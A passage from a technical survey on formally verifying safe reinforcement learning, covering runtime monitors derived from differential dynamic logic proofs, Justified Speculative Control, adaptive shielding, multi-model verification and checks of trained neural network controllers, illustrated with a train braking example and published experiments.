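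Linear temporal-difference learning comes closest to an affine system. If the train follows a known route with known rewards, the features at each step are known, and every update multiplies the weights by a known matrix and adds a known vector. But if the weights influence how the train drives, the route isn't known in advance, so the features and the matrix are uncertain.

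## How can a safety proof cover a learner that the model leaves out?

Provers and reachability tools are both hard to use when a learner's table or weights are part of the model. The original train proof avoids this problem because it covers any controller that accelerates only when the guard permits. An engineer can therefore leave the learner out of the model, run it as ordinary software, and check each action before the train carries it out. Fulton and Platzer developed this idea into a method called Justified Speculative Control. It needs two runtime monitors, which KeYmaera X can generate from a proved model.

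### From a proof to a runtime check

The software has to check an action before it takes effect. A monitor for x ≤ e would raise the alarm only after the train had passed e. Checking the loop invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, is also too late, because once it fails, not even full braking can stop the train before it passes e.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to derive such a check from the model. Let x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ be the values measured at the end of a control cycle. The formula

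```
⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the measured ones. It would be hard to evaluate on board, since it contains a free choice and a differential equation. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance, using the axioms of dL. The choice becomes an "or", the test becomes a condition, and the differential equation becomes its solution after t⁺ seconds. For the train, this leaves plain arithmetic:

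```
CM  ≡  a⁺ = −B  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e)

MM  ≡  CM ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0
          ∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺
          ∧ x⁺ = x + v·t⁺ + a⁺·(t⁺)²/2
```

The controller monitor, CM, checks the chosen action before the train carries it out. Its full version also checks that v is not negative and that the controller has changed only a. The model monitor, MM, runs one cycle later and checks that the train moved as the differential equation predicts.

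Evaluating one of these formulas for given numbers takes time proportional to the formula's length. The slow step, quantifier elimination, happens before the train leaves the depot. To deal with rounding, ModelPlex replaces each number with a small interval that contains it. It accepts an action only if the condition holds for all values in these intervals, so rounding can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

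The model monitor can detect a fault too late for the train to stop before e, as can happen on the wet rails. Suppose e is at 29 metres and the train is at 11 metres, moving at 12 metres per second. After one second of full braking, the model predicts a position of 21 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second. If the brakes yield only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, the train is at 21.5 metres and still moving at 9 metres per second. MM is now false, so the software detects the mismatch. Even if the brakes recovered at once, though, the train would stop at about 31.6 metres, past e.

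Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which rejects an action if some deviation within a stated bound could break the invariant before the next cycle. They point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real physics can differ from the model without limit. Modellers can also include expected deviations in the model. The car model in Fulton and Platzer's review article adds a bounded disturbance to the acceleration and computes braking distances for the worst case. If wet rails can reduce the train's braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, its worst-case braking distance from 10 metres per second rises from 12.5 metres to 16.7. With this reduction included in the model, the monitor no longer flags ordinary rain as an error.

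### The algorithm

Justified Speculative Control places the two monitors around an ordinary reinforcement learning loop. In slightly rearranged form, the algorithm is

```
 1  previous := start;  current := start;  action := none
 2  while current is not a final state:
 3      if MM(previous, action, current):
 4          allowed := all actions u with CM(current, u)
 5      else:
 6          allowed := all actions
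 7      action := choose(allowed)
 8      previous := current
 9      current := state after taking action in the environment
10      update(previous, action, current)
```

Line 1 sets up a fictitious first cycle in which the train did nothing and nothing changed, so that the model monitor is true at the start. Line 3 then asks in every cycle whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, line 4 keeps only the actions that the controller monitor accepts, and line 7 lets the learner pick one of them. Lines 8 and 9 carry out the action and read the sensors. Line 10 passes the result to the learner, which corrects its table or its weights. (The published listing keeps passing the initial "do nothing" action to the model monitor, apparently by mistake. The formal definition uses the latest action, as here.)

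For the guarded train with e at 20 metres, the learner receives a set containing only braking in each of the first two seconds, so its estimates make no difference. After that, it has more than one action to choose from.

Lines 5 and 6 are the speculative part. They let the learner take any action when the last movement did not fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer would instead switch to a verified fallback action, such as full braking. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof no longer applies, so the actions it permits are not known to be safe and the others are not known to be dangerous. This reasoning is fair if the model is badly wrong, but less convincing if a sensor gives one bad reading just before e, because the algorithm then lets the learner accelerate where it may never have been allowed to do so before.

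### Two functions in place of a learner

The algorithm contains no Q-table, neural network or exploration rule. For their proof, Fulton and Platzer rewrite it as three recurrence relations:

```
uᵢ    =  choose(Lᵢ, {u : CM(sᵢ, u) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)})
sᵢ₊₁  =  E(sᵢ, uᵢ)
Lᵢ₊₁  =  update(Lᵢ, sᵢ, uᵢ)
```

Here sᵢ is the state of the physical system in cycle i, uᵢ is the action, E is the real environment, and Lᵢ is the learned state. For the two-cell learner, Lᵢ would be the four table entries, `choose` would be the ε-greedy rule, and `update` would be the Q-learning formula. For a deep learner, Lᵢ would be a list of weights and `update` would be a training step. The proof requires only that `choose` return a member of the set it receives.

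These relations are written in ordinary mathematics, not dL, so L does not appear in the dL model. In them, one symbol stands for a table of any size.

### The theorem

The safety theorem has these premises:

- KeYmaera X has proved `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`, and the system starts in a state that satisfies Init.
- The environment is accurately modelled. Whenever Ctrl permits an action, the environment's response is one that Plant allows.
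- Ctrl permits at least one action in each state.

Every state the learner reaches is then safe, during training and afterwards, as long as the monitor stays in place. The formal version of the theorem does not need the last premise, that an action is always available, because it ends the run when `choose` receives an empty set. Ending the run does not stop a real train, so an engineer still has to prove that premise. For the train this is easy, because braking is always permitted.

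The proof is an induction over control cycles. Proving the dL formula required a loop invariant J. For the train, J is the condition that the stopping point is no further than e. The start state satisfies Init and therefore J. The induction hypothesis is that J holds in cycle i.

1. The environment has followed the model so far, so MM is true and `choose` receives only actions that CM accepts.
2. Whichever of these actions it returns, Ctrl has a run that takes the same action.
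3. Because the environment is accurately modelled, Plant has a run that leads to the next state sᵢ₊₁.
4. So `Ctrl; Plant` can lead from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, and the dL proof has already established that every such run preserves J.

J therefore holds in every cycle, and J implies Safe. No step of the proof uses the learned state L, so the theorem holds even if `choose` always picks the worst permitted action. The same proof covers Q-learning, deep networks and algorithms not yet invented. Engineers can retrain the network, add hidden units or switch to another algorithm without redoing the proof, although the learner's own code remains unverified.

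For the same reason, the theorem does not show whether the program learns anything, since a train that brakes to a halt and stays there is safe even if the program has learned nothing.

The theorem also concerns the states at which the software reads its sensors. Between readings, the train is safe only if its physics follows Plant for the whole cycle, not just at the end. If an engineer freezes the policy and removes the monitor, the policy can choose an action that the monitor used to block. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to extracted policies, provided a known safe fallback is available.

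### Cruise control

Fulton and Platzer tested the method with Q-learning on the simulated car that follows another car. The model uses the distance between the two cars and their relative speed. It always permits dropping back, permits closing in only under a guard like the train's, and permits keeping the relative speed only when it is zero. After training, they ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which full braking could prevent a crash. They counted a run as steady if the car neither crashed nor lost the car in front.

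| Conditions | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, 1,000 training steps | monitored | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| | plain | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Accurate model, 100,000 training steps | monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| | plain | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Position errors, 100,000 training steps | monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| | plain | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

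With an accurate model, the monitored learner had no crashes, as the theorem predicts, while plain Q-learning crashed from about 82% of the starts. But the monitored learner fell too far behind the lead car from 96% of the starts. The paper's text reports fewer fall-behind states for the monitored learner than for plain Q-learning, but the published figures show more than five times as many.

The monitor produced more steady runs, 473 against 72 without it, which Fulton and Platzer take as a sign that monitoring makes learning more efficient. But among the starts that did not end in a crash, 3.7% were steady with the monitor and 3.1% without it, so the monitor seems mainly to have turned crashes into runs that lost the lead car. Neither learner had much practice. If a training step means one update, 100,000 steps give an average of fewer than two updates for each of the roughly 60,000 table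 entries.

In the runs with position errors, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with 5% probability. The model does not include such jumps, so the theorem no longer applies. Even so, the monitored learner crashed from only 5 starts. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of its crashes to the injected faults.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that encourages a learner outside the model to return to situations where the proof applies. The model monitor normally returns only true or false. The variant measures how far the observed state is from the predicted one, and rewards the learner for making this difference small. On the wet rails, for instance, the train would have been off by half a metre and 1 metre per second. Crashes fell from 3 to 2 with a perturbation of 5%, from 18 to 16 with 25%, and from 41 to 34 with 50%. These differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer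 call the experiments preliminary.

### Learning from camera images

The cruise-control learner received exact distances from the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with images. The learner is a deep network that takes the whole image as input and is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The controller monitor needs numerical positions, so a separate neural network, trained beforehand, locates the objects that matter for safety.

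Hunt and colleagues trained this object detector using only one picture of each object and one background. They generated practice images by pasting the objects onto the background at different positions and angles. Speed and heading came from separate sensors. The detector does not have to recognise objects that affect only the reward, because the learner can find those in the image.

If the monitor rejects an action, the software replaces it with a permitted action chosen at random. This happens outside the learner, which receives only the resulting image and reward. In effect, the learner is working in a changed environment where dangerous actions have harmless effects. For the train at 10 metres per second with e at 20 metres, "accelerate" and "brake" would both apply the brakes.

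With this arrangement, Hunt and colleagues can also prove that every safe policy earns the same expected reward in the changed environment as in the original, and that every policy in the changed environment corresponds to a safe policy in the original. The best policy in the changed environment is therefore the best safe policy in the original. Existing convergence theorems also apply to the changed environment, unless they depend on special properties of the original. A convergence proof and a dL safety proof can thus cover the same learner without a single formula stating both results.

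Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- In the XO task, the learner collects X symbols and avoids O symbols.
- In cruise control, it follows another car without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal finding, it steers around obstacles to a target, and a collision ends the attempt.
- In the "pointmesses" task, it earns reward for cleaning up messes on its way to a target. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so a learner can earn more by crashing and then cleaning up.

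The table gives the median of at least four training runs per task:

| Task | Final reward, plain | Final reward, monitored | Unsafe actions, plain | Unsafe actions, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

This result is much better than the 2018 experiment's, since safety barely reduced reward, and in two tasks the safe learner earned considerably more than the other. However, neither learner did well in goal finding or pointmesses.

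The safety guarantee now depends on the object detector. The dL model keeps the vehicle more than a fixed distance ε away from obstacles, and Hunt and colleagues assume that every detected position is within ε of the true one. They call this a strong assumption. Nobody had a method for verifying that a detector meets such a bound, and detectors can also fail in other ways, such as missing an object altogether.

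Besides the bound, the theorem assumes that the detected positions themselves move as the differential equations predict. If the detector places a stationary signal at 29.3 metres in one image and at 28.8 in the next, both readings may be within ε of the true position, but the signal cannot move in the model. Unlike Justified Speculative Control, the method has no model monitor, so it would not detect such a mismatch while running.

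### Monitored deep learning in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems apply the same principle to harder control problems, usually without dL. Feng and colleagues do build directly on Justified Speculative Control, with monitors that adapt to new knowledge about the environment. Much of the other work is designed to avoid finding an invariant by hand.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains a backup policy to bring a robot quickly and safely back to a small set of states already certified as safe. During operation, the software calculates where the backup policy would lead, and this calculation implicitly defines the states that the robot may enter. As in Justified Speculative Control, any reinforcement learning algorithm can then pursue the reward. Yun and colleagues tested the method on robotic tasks with up to ten state variables, which they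 describe as a range where earlier provably safe methods struggle. The typical car and quadcopter models mentioned earlier also have about ten. The size of the reward-seeking network does not count towards this number.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (November 2026) describes a drone experiment in which safety was separate from learning. A network flies a drone through narrow mazes, and a filter can correct its commands. Before training, every flight without the filter hit a wall. With the filter, no flight hit a wall, but none reached its goal. The filter also kept the drone within its limits while the network's weights changed in flight, although these updates trained the network to imitate a conventional planner, not to maximize a reward.

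The same experiment suggests that a learner should train with its filter. When the researchers added the filter only at deployment, the drone stopped in the maze. A network trained with the filter kept enough forward acceleration to move.

For small discrete worlds, monitoring has become easy to set up. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state before training and then blocks the risky ones. Such a filter is commonly called a shield. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

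Action filters can also fail to help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested one on small drones that had learned to keep apart, with their satellite positioning degraded. The filter did not measurably improve safety. It checked only one step ahead and overrode avoidance manoeuvres that the drones had learned to carry out over several steps. Correcting the drones' observations with the same worst-case position estimate reduced near collisions by 90%. These results do not contradict Fulton and Platzer's theorem, which assumes known positions and a proved invariant, but they show how much those assumptions matter.

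Perception generally remains a weak point. According to *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of how perception can go wrong. Without such a model, a shield can guard against every possible error, however unlikely, but it may then block so many actions that it becomes unusable.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a filter on an F-16 fighter jet, with a human pilot in place of the learner. The filter uses a control barrier function, a numerical safety margin that must not fall below zero. (For the train, this margin could be e − x − v²/(2B).) The filter kept the pilot within limits on altitude, area and g-forces, and changed the pilot's commands only when necessary. It is designed for both human and AI operators.

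Learned policies on real robots more often come with probabilistic guarantees. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep a robot safe with high probability throughout learning by requiring each plan to be safe under several sampled versions of the uncertain physics. They demonstrated this on robotic hardware. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the safety limits into the training updates and transfers the resulting policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. Neither method needs a hand-written set of permitted actions. But Hunt and colleagues argue that high probability is generally not enough where lives are at stake, because the guarantee must also hold in rare cases.

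## Which parts of learning can be brought into the model after all?

A monitor that never changes can be overly cautious. To allow for wet rails, an engineer must assume weak brakes, so the train keeps the longer stopping distance on dry days too, however often its sensors show that the brakes work well. Researchers have found ways to put some of what a system learns into its safety model, though not the learning algorithm itself. They have added measured bounds on the physics, sets of alternative models, and the input-output behaviour of a trained network.

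### Bounds that tighten with experience

Feng and colleagues call their method adaptive shielding. In one of their train models, the controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at θu + φ. The gain θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant disturbance. Nobody knows either number exactly, but the software always has a lower bound θlo and an upper bound θhi for the gain, and an upper bound φhi for the disturbance. These three bounds appear in the dL model as symbols, and the invariant becomes

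```
Inv  ≡  θlo·B − φhi > 0  ∧  x + v²/(2·(θlo·B − φhi)) ≤ e
```

The expression θlo·B − φhi is the braking rate that the train is sure to achieve. The table shows how better bounds help a train travelling at 10 metres per second, with B = 4, A = 2 and T = 1 as before. The last column gives the minimum distance from e at which the train may accelerate for another second.

| What the software knows | Guaranteed braking | Distance to stop | Distance needed to accelerate |
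|---|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.8 and 1.2, φ at most 0.2 | 3.0 m/s² | 16.7 m | 37.8 m |
| θ between 0.95 and 1.05, φ at most 0.05 | 3.75 m/s² | 13.3 m | 30.8 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 4.0 m/s² | 12.5 m | 29 m |

One proof covers all values of the bounds, just as the original proof covered all values of A, B and T. When the software obtains a better bound, it can use the new number in the guard without a new proof.

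(The published version lets the train choose any command between −B and A, and its guard uses θhi for all of them. For gentle braking, this overestimates how much the train slows down, so a correct guard needs θlo when u is negative. The example is not one of the paper's four case studies, for which KeYmaera X checked the proofs.)

The proof of a control cycle treats the bounds as constants, but they may change before the next cycle, and the invariant must still hold when they do. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate proof that tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive. In the train model, raising θlo or lowering φhi increases the guaranteed braking rate, so a train that had room to stop under the old bounds also has room under the new ones. Loosening the bounds could break the invariant. A train 15 metres short of e satisfies it with the bounds in the second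 row, but if the software then went back to the first row, the train would need 16.7 metres, and even full braking might not be enough. The software therefore accepts a new global bound only if it is tighter than the old one.

Some knowledge does go out of date. Another train model has an unknown track slope, which adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. The model assumes that f changes by at most k per metre. A variable y holds an upper bound on f at the train's current position, and the plant includes the equation y′ = kv, so the bound loosens as the train moves. With k = 0.0025, a bound of 0.5 metres per second squared rises to 0.75 after 100 metres, unless a new measurement lowers it.

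### The probability of a wrong bound

The measurements are noisy, so a bound based on them may be wrong. Suppose the train coasts with u = 0, and its sensor reports φ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. To keep the chance of a wrong bound to one in a million, the software must add 4.75 standard deviations, or about 0.48, to a single reading. If it averages 100 independent readings, the margin shrinks to about 0.05. If those readings average 0, φhi is about 0.05, as in the second row of the table.

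Each such inference uses part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of error that the engineers accept. A budget of 10⁻⁵ allows ten inferences at 10⁻⁶ each, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. Once the budget is used up, the train keeps driving with the software's current global bounds. By the safety theorem, a run of any length is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. This holds if the initial bounds are correct, the start state satisfies the invariant, and the model describes the physics and the sensor noise correctly.

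The program that decides which readings to average may use the time and location of each reading, but not its value. If it could pick the lowest of 100 readings, the chance of a wrong bound would be about a hundred times higher. The program also must not reuse a reading in a later cycle, because that reading may have influenced where the train went next.

In KeYmaera X, the user proves statements that don't involve these probabilities, such as "if the reading equals φ − η, then φ is at most the reading plus η", where η is the noise. Feng and colleagues account for the probabilities with a general theorem that they proved outside dL.

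### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One train repeatedly crosses the same hill, and a second train faces a different track in every episode. A robot has to find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft has to avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the collision-avoidance rules. The researchers ran the second train with two kinds of track and sensor. The table gives averages over three training runs:

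| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No learner crashed with either shield. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield, and in the bridge task the robot could succeed only with the adaptive one. With the fixed shield, it could never determine the bridge's position with enough certainty to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it detected the bridge.

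In three of the studies, the learner also decided how to use the safety budget. On irregular tracks with a precise sensor, where old readings soon stop being useful, a fixed rule that averaged the available readings at every step earned 9.6, but it earned only 6.4 with the noisy sensor. Averaging every 20 steps earned 8.5 with the precise sensor and 8.7 with the noisy one, and the learned strategy earned 9.1 with both. Bad decisions about the budget can waste it but cannot make the bounds unsound.

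The size of the budget affects safety. The runs in the table used 10⁻⁷ per episode, except on the single hill, where the total for all of training was 10⁻³. With a budget of 10⁻¹ per episode, the noisy train crashed an average of 124 times during training. The budgets also add up across episodes, so 10,000 episodes at 10⁻⁷ each allow a total error probability of 10⁻³.

The four studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. The shields never took more than 15% of training time.

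The dL models for the trains contain the slope bound but no part of the soft actor-critic algorithm, which stores up to a million past steps. If each step takes six numbers, as assumed earlier, that memory alone would add six million variables to a hybrid program.

### Several models at once

Bounds are useful when engineers know the form of the equations but not all the numbers. Sometimes they are unsure of the form too. For example, a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step into the road, and each possibility needs a different model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take an action only if the controller monitors of all the models accept it. After each step, the software discards every model whose model monitor rejects what happened.

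Suppose the train's software has a dry-rail model with a braking rate of 4 and a wet-rail model with a rate of 3. The train starts at 10 metres per second, with e 24 metres ahead. To accelerate safely, it would need 29 metres under the dry-rail model and 35 under the wet-rail model, so it brakes. One second later, the dry-rail model predicts a position of 8 metres and a speed of 6 metres per second, while the wet-rail model predicts 8.5 and 7. If the sensors report 8 and 6, the software discards the wet-rail model. The learner may now accelerate, because the dry-rail model requires e to be at least 23 metres from the starting point and it is at 24. Under the wet-rail model, the requirement would have been 25.7 metres, and the train would have had to keep braking.

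The rest of the algorithm is Justified Speculative Control, with the same unspecified functions `choose` and `update`. Every state the system reaches is safe under these conditions:

- At least one of the initial models is accurate, in the same sense as in the theorem for a single model.
- That model has a dL safety proof, and the system starts in a state that the proof covers.
- In every state, at least one action passes the monitors of all the remaining models.

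The accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so the software never discards it, and every action must pass its monitor. The rest of the argument is the same as for a single model. Wrong models in the set can make the system more cautious but not less safe. However, the last condition can be difficult to meet. For example, hard braking might be unsafe in a model with a lorry close behind the car but necessary in a model with a pedestrian ahead.

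If none of the models is accurate, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the published algorithm may end up with no restrictions, because once it has discarded every model, no monitors remain to reject an action. Sensor noise could also cause it to discard every model. A measured speed of 6.1 metres per second contradicts both train models, unless the engineer has built some tolerance into them. Feng and colleagues present their support for noisy measurements as an advance over this method.

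Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that runs experiments. Braking distinguishes dry rails from wet ones, while accelerating does not, so the software sometimes forces an action that would rule out a model, provided that all the monitors accept it. If such an action exists for every wrong model in every state, the set of models shrinks to the accurate one with probability 1. The train meets this condition only while it is moving, because braking has no effect on a stationary train. This convergence theorem, proved in ordinary mathematics, is about the safety models and does not imply that the policy converges.

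Fulton and Platzer produce the initial set with verification-preserving model updates, which are programs that transform a model together with its proof. An update takes a dL formula and its KeYmaera X proof script, and returns a new formula with a script that proves it. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the differential equations. If the disturbance in the train model can be as large as D, the guard has to use B − D for braking and A + D for acceleration, and the proof has to change accordingly. Other updates insert measured values for parameters, replace worst-case bounds with closer approximations, or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle. One update needs no initial model and derives linear differential equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data.

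These computations take a lot of processing time, so engineers would normally run them before the system goes into service. The system can then rule out models as it runs, but it cannot quickly add one that nobody foresaw.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control system in which an unknown factor scales the car's acceleration and changes between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the learner with several models never crashed, while Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times and earned less reward. In a second simulation, a car crosses an intersection with another car and then meets a pedestrian. The learner restores its full set of models between these two tasks, since observations of the other car do not show what the pedestrian will do. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand for these experiments, so the proofs do not cover the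 code that ran.

### Checking a finished network

Once training has ended, engineers can check a frozen network against the controller monitor before it goes into service. In their 2024 work on neural network controllers, Teuber and colleagues call this method VerSAILLE. KeYmaera X first proves a control envelope safe and derives the controller monitor CM from it. A separate tool then checks the statement

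```
Inv → CM(x, v, action chosen by the network)
```

for all positions x and speeds v. In other words, the tool searches for a state from which the train could still stop in time, but where the network accelerates although the guard forbids it. With e at 29 metres, one such state would be x = 11 and v = 12, from which only immediate full braking stops the train in time.

If the tool finds no such state, the train under the network's control is safe for unlimited time. The dL proof has already dealt with the differential equations and the sequence of time steps, so the network check contains neither and avoids the growing approximation errors that limit reachability tools. Only the separate tool uses the network's weights, so if engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the check, but the dL proof remains valid.

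Fast tools for verifying neural networks usually accept only linear conditions in a simple format, while the train's guard contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, for networks built from piecewise linear functions such as max(0, z). It works as follows:

1. Enclose each nonlinear expression between upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces.
2. Divide the possible inputs into regions, and ask an existing network verifier about all the unsafe outputs for each region.
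3. If the verifier reports a possible violation, find the surrounding set of inputs on which the network is a single linear function.
4. Check the original polynomial condition exactly on that set.

The exact check removes false alarms caused by the approximation. It has at most as many variables as the network has inputs, so for the train it would have two, regardless of the number of weights. Mosaic always gives the right answer in principle, although its worst-case running time is exponential. Dividing the inputs carefully also greatly reduces the number of queries. In the aircraft study, a simple method could have produced up to 39 trillion, while Mosaic produced 19,000.

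That study examined neural networks for an airborne collision avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The control envelope and its invariant came from an earlier dL proof. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The result depends on the advice that the pilot has already received:

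| Previous advice | Result | Total time | Time to first violation | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
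| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

The unsafe cases took hours because the tool listed every region in which the network gives dangerous advice. In one of them, after the pilot has been told to climb, the network recommends a descent that leads to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only with Mosaic's exact check, because the approximation alone produced false alarms.

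The two safe results exclude cases in which the network indicates no conflict, and they apply only to intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues also considered climbing and descending intruders, they found violations after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

For a cruise control network, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to either complete the proof or list all violations. The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the tool showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

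The aircraft networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. The example network, with two layers of 64 units, is smaller, so this kind of check may be feasible once its weights are frozen. The researchers say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that really are safe for unlimited time.

Mitsch proposes a closer connection, in which the hybrid program includes a summary of the network. The summary consists of branches of the form `?P; u := *; ?Q`, meaning that in any state where P holds, the network's output u satisfies Q. For the train, one branch might specify that the network always brakes within 30 metres of e at speeds above 10 metres per second. The tool Fanoos can extract such descriptions from a network, and KeYmaera X could then try to prove that they imply safety. If the proof fails, the failed case shows where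 to retrain the network or refine the summary. Mitsch presents this as a framework with open problems.

The same framework also uses the safety model to guide training by making the monitor part of the reward. For the train, e minus the left side of the guard measures how safe it is to accelerate. At 10 metres per second with e at 20 metres, this margin is 20 − 29 = −9, so the learner can receive a penalty for choosing to accelerate even if the train has not overrun e.

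### A hybrid model of online learning

None of these methods puts the learning algorithm itself into the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Potok, 2018), a thesis at the University of Illinois, seems to do so. It presents a framework called FoRShield, with "a generic hybrid systems model for online RL". In its example, a drone learns to fight a fire on a grid of 16 cells. A learned planner decides which cell the drone should go to next, and a conventional controller flies it there.

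The model is a hybrid automaton whose state has four parts: the physical state of the drone, the map of the fire, the current goal, and the planner. The planner is the learned policy, so the policy is part of the state and changes during operation, as it would in a full model of a learner. But the automaton represents the planner as a single object, which can be any function from observations and the current goal to a new goal. A function `Le` replaces the planner with another whenever the drone reaches a goal or the shield rejects a goal.

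The automaton does not specify how `Le` works, and its inputs do not include a reward. Potok introduces rewards only when describing the implementation, where `Le` is an actor-critic algorithm with one neural network that chooses the drone's destinations and another that estimates how good the situation is. The automaton's planner and `Le` play the same roles as the learned state L and the function `update` in Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer wrote outside the hybrid model. Potok includes the planner and `Le` in the model itself.

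The verification software does not analyse `Le` either. For each pair of start and destination cells, a reachability tool called DryVR computes where the drone might fly, and the shield rejects the destination if any of those positions is unsafe. This calculation does not depend on the planner, so the safety theorem holds for any `Le`, provided the tool never misses a reachable state and the first goal is safe. The 16 cells form 256 pairs, and checking them took 7 to 22 minutes in each of five scenarios.

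With this shield, the drone never made an unsafe flight during training. Potok also tried two simpler checks, one that tested a straight line and one that tested a single simulated flight, instead of all possible flights. In the four scenarios with complete results, these checks let through between 4 and 3,560 unsafe flights. In the fifth scenario, where the fire spreads in two directions, the learner had not found a workable way to put out the fire after 187 hours of training with the full shield.

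When the shield rejects an unsafe goal, `Le` supplies a new planner and the shield checks its proposal. No time passes in the model during these steps, so if no planner ever proposes a safe goal, the drone never moves again and still counts as safe. A real drone would need a fallback action, like the train's brakes. Potok also defines what it means for the drone to complete its mission, but the theorem covers only safety. Proving that the drone eventually puts out the fire would require assumptions about `Le`, which Potok left unspecified.

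## Where have learning algorithms themselves been verified, and could one proof cover everything?

Monitors restrict what a learner can do, and network checks examine what it has learned, but neither proves that the learning works. In CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues object that such methods leave the learner's implementation in the trusted base, the code and assumptions that a proof relies on but does not check.

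The objection has less force for safety alone, because a separate monitor can keep the train safe even if the learning code is wrong. Suppose a programmer mistypes the Q-learning update and subtracts the correction instead of adding it. Each step then pushes an entry in the table away from its target, and the values become useless. The train still cannot pass e, provided that the monitor's code is right, that it checks every action after the learner has chosen it, and that the learner cannot overwrite it. But the train would run very late, and to rule out such a mistake somebody has to prove that the update rule works.

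### What a general proof assistant adds

People have proved such results in Coq, Isabelle and Lean. In these general-purpose proof assistants, users can define almost any mathematical object and write proofs about it, and the software checks every logical step.

A variable in dL holds one real number, while a variable in Lean can also hold a function. A Q-table can therefore be a single object that assigns a number to each state and action, however many there are. A policy is a function too, so a theorem can begin with "for every policy". Lean users can also define a probability measure on infinite runs and state that a table converges with probability 1, which dL has no practical way to express. But they must often prove facts that a textbook takes for granted.

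### Planning with known probabilities

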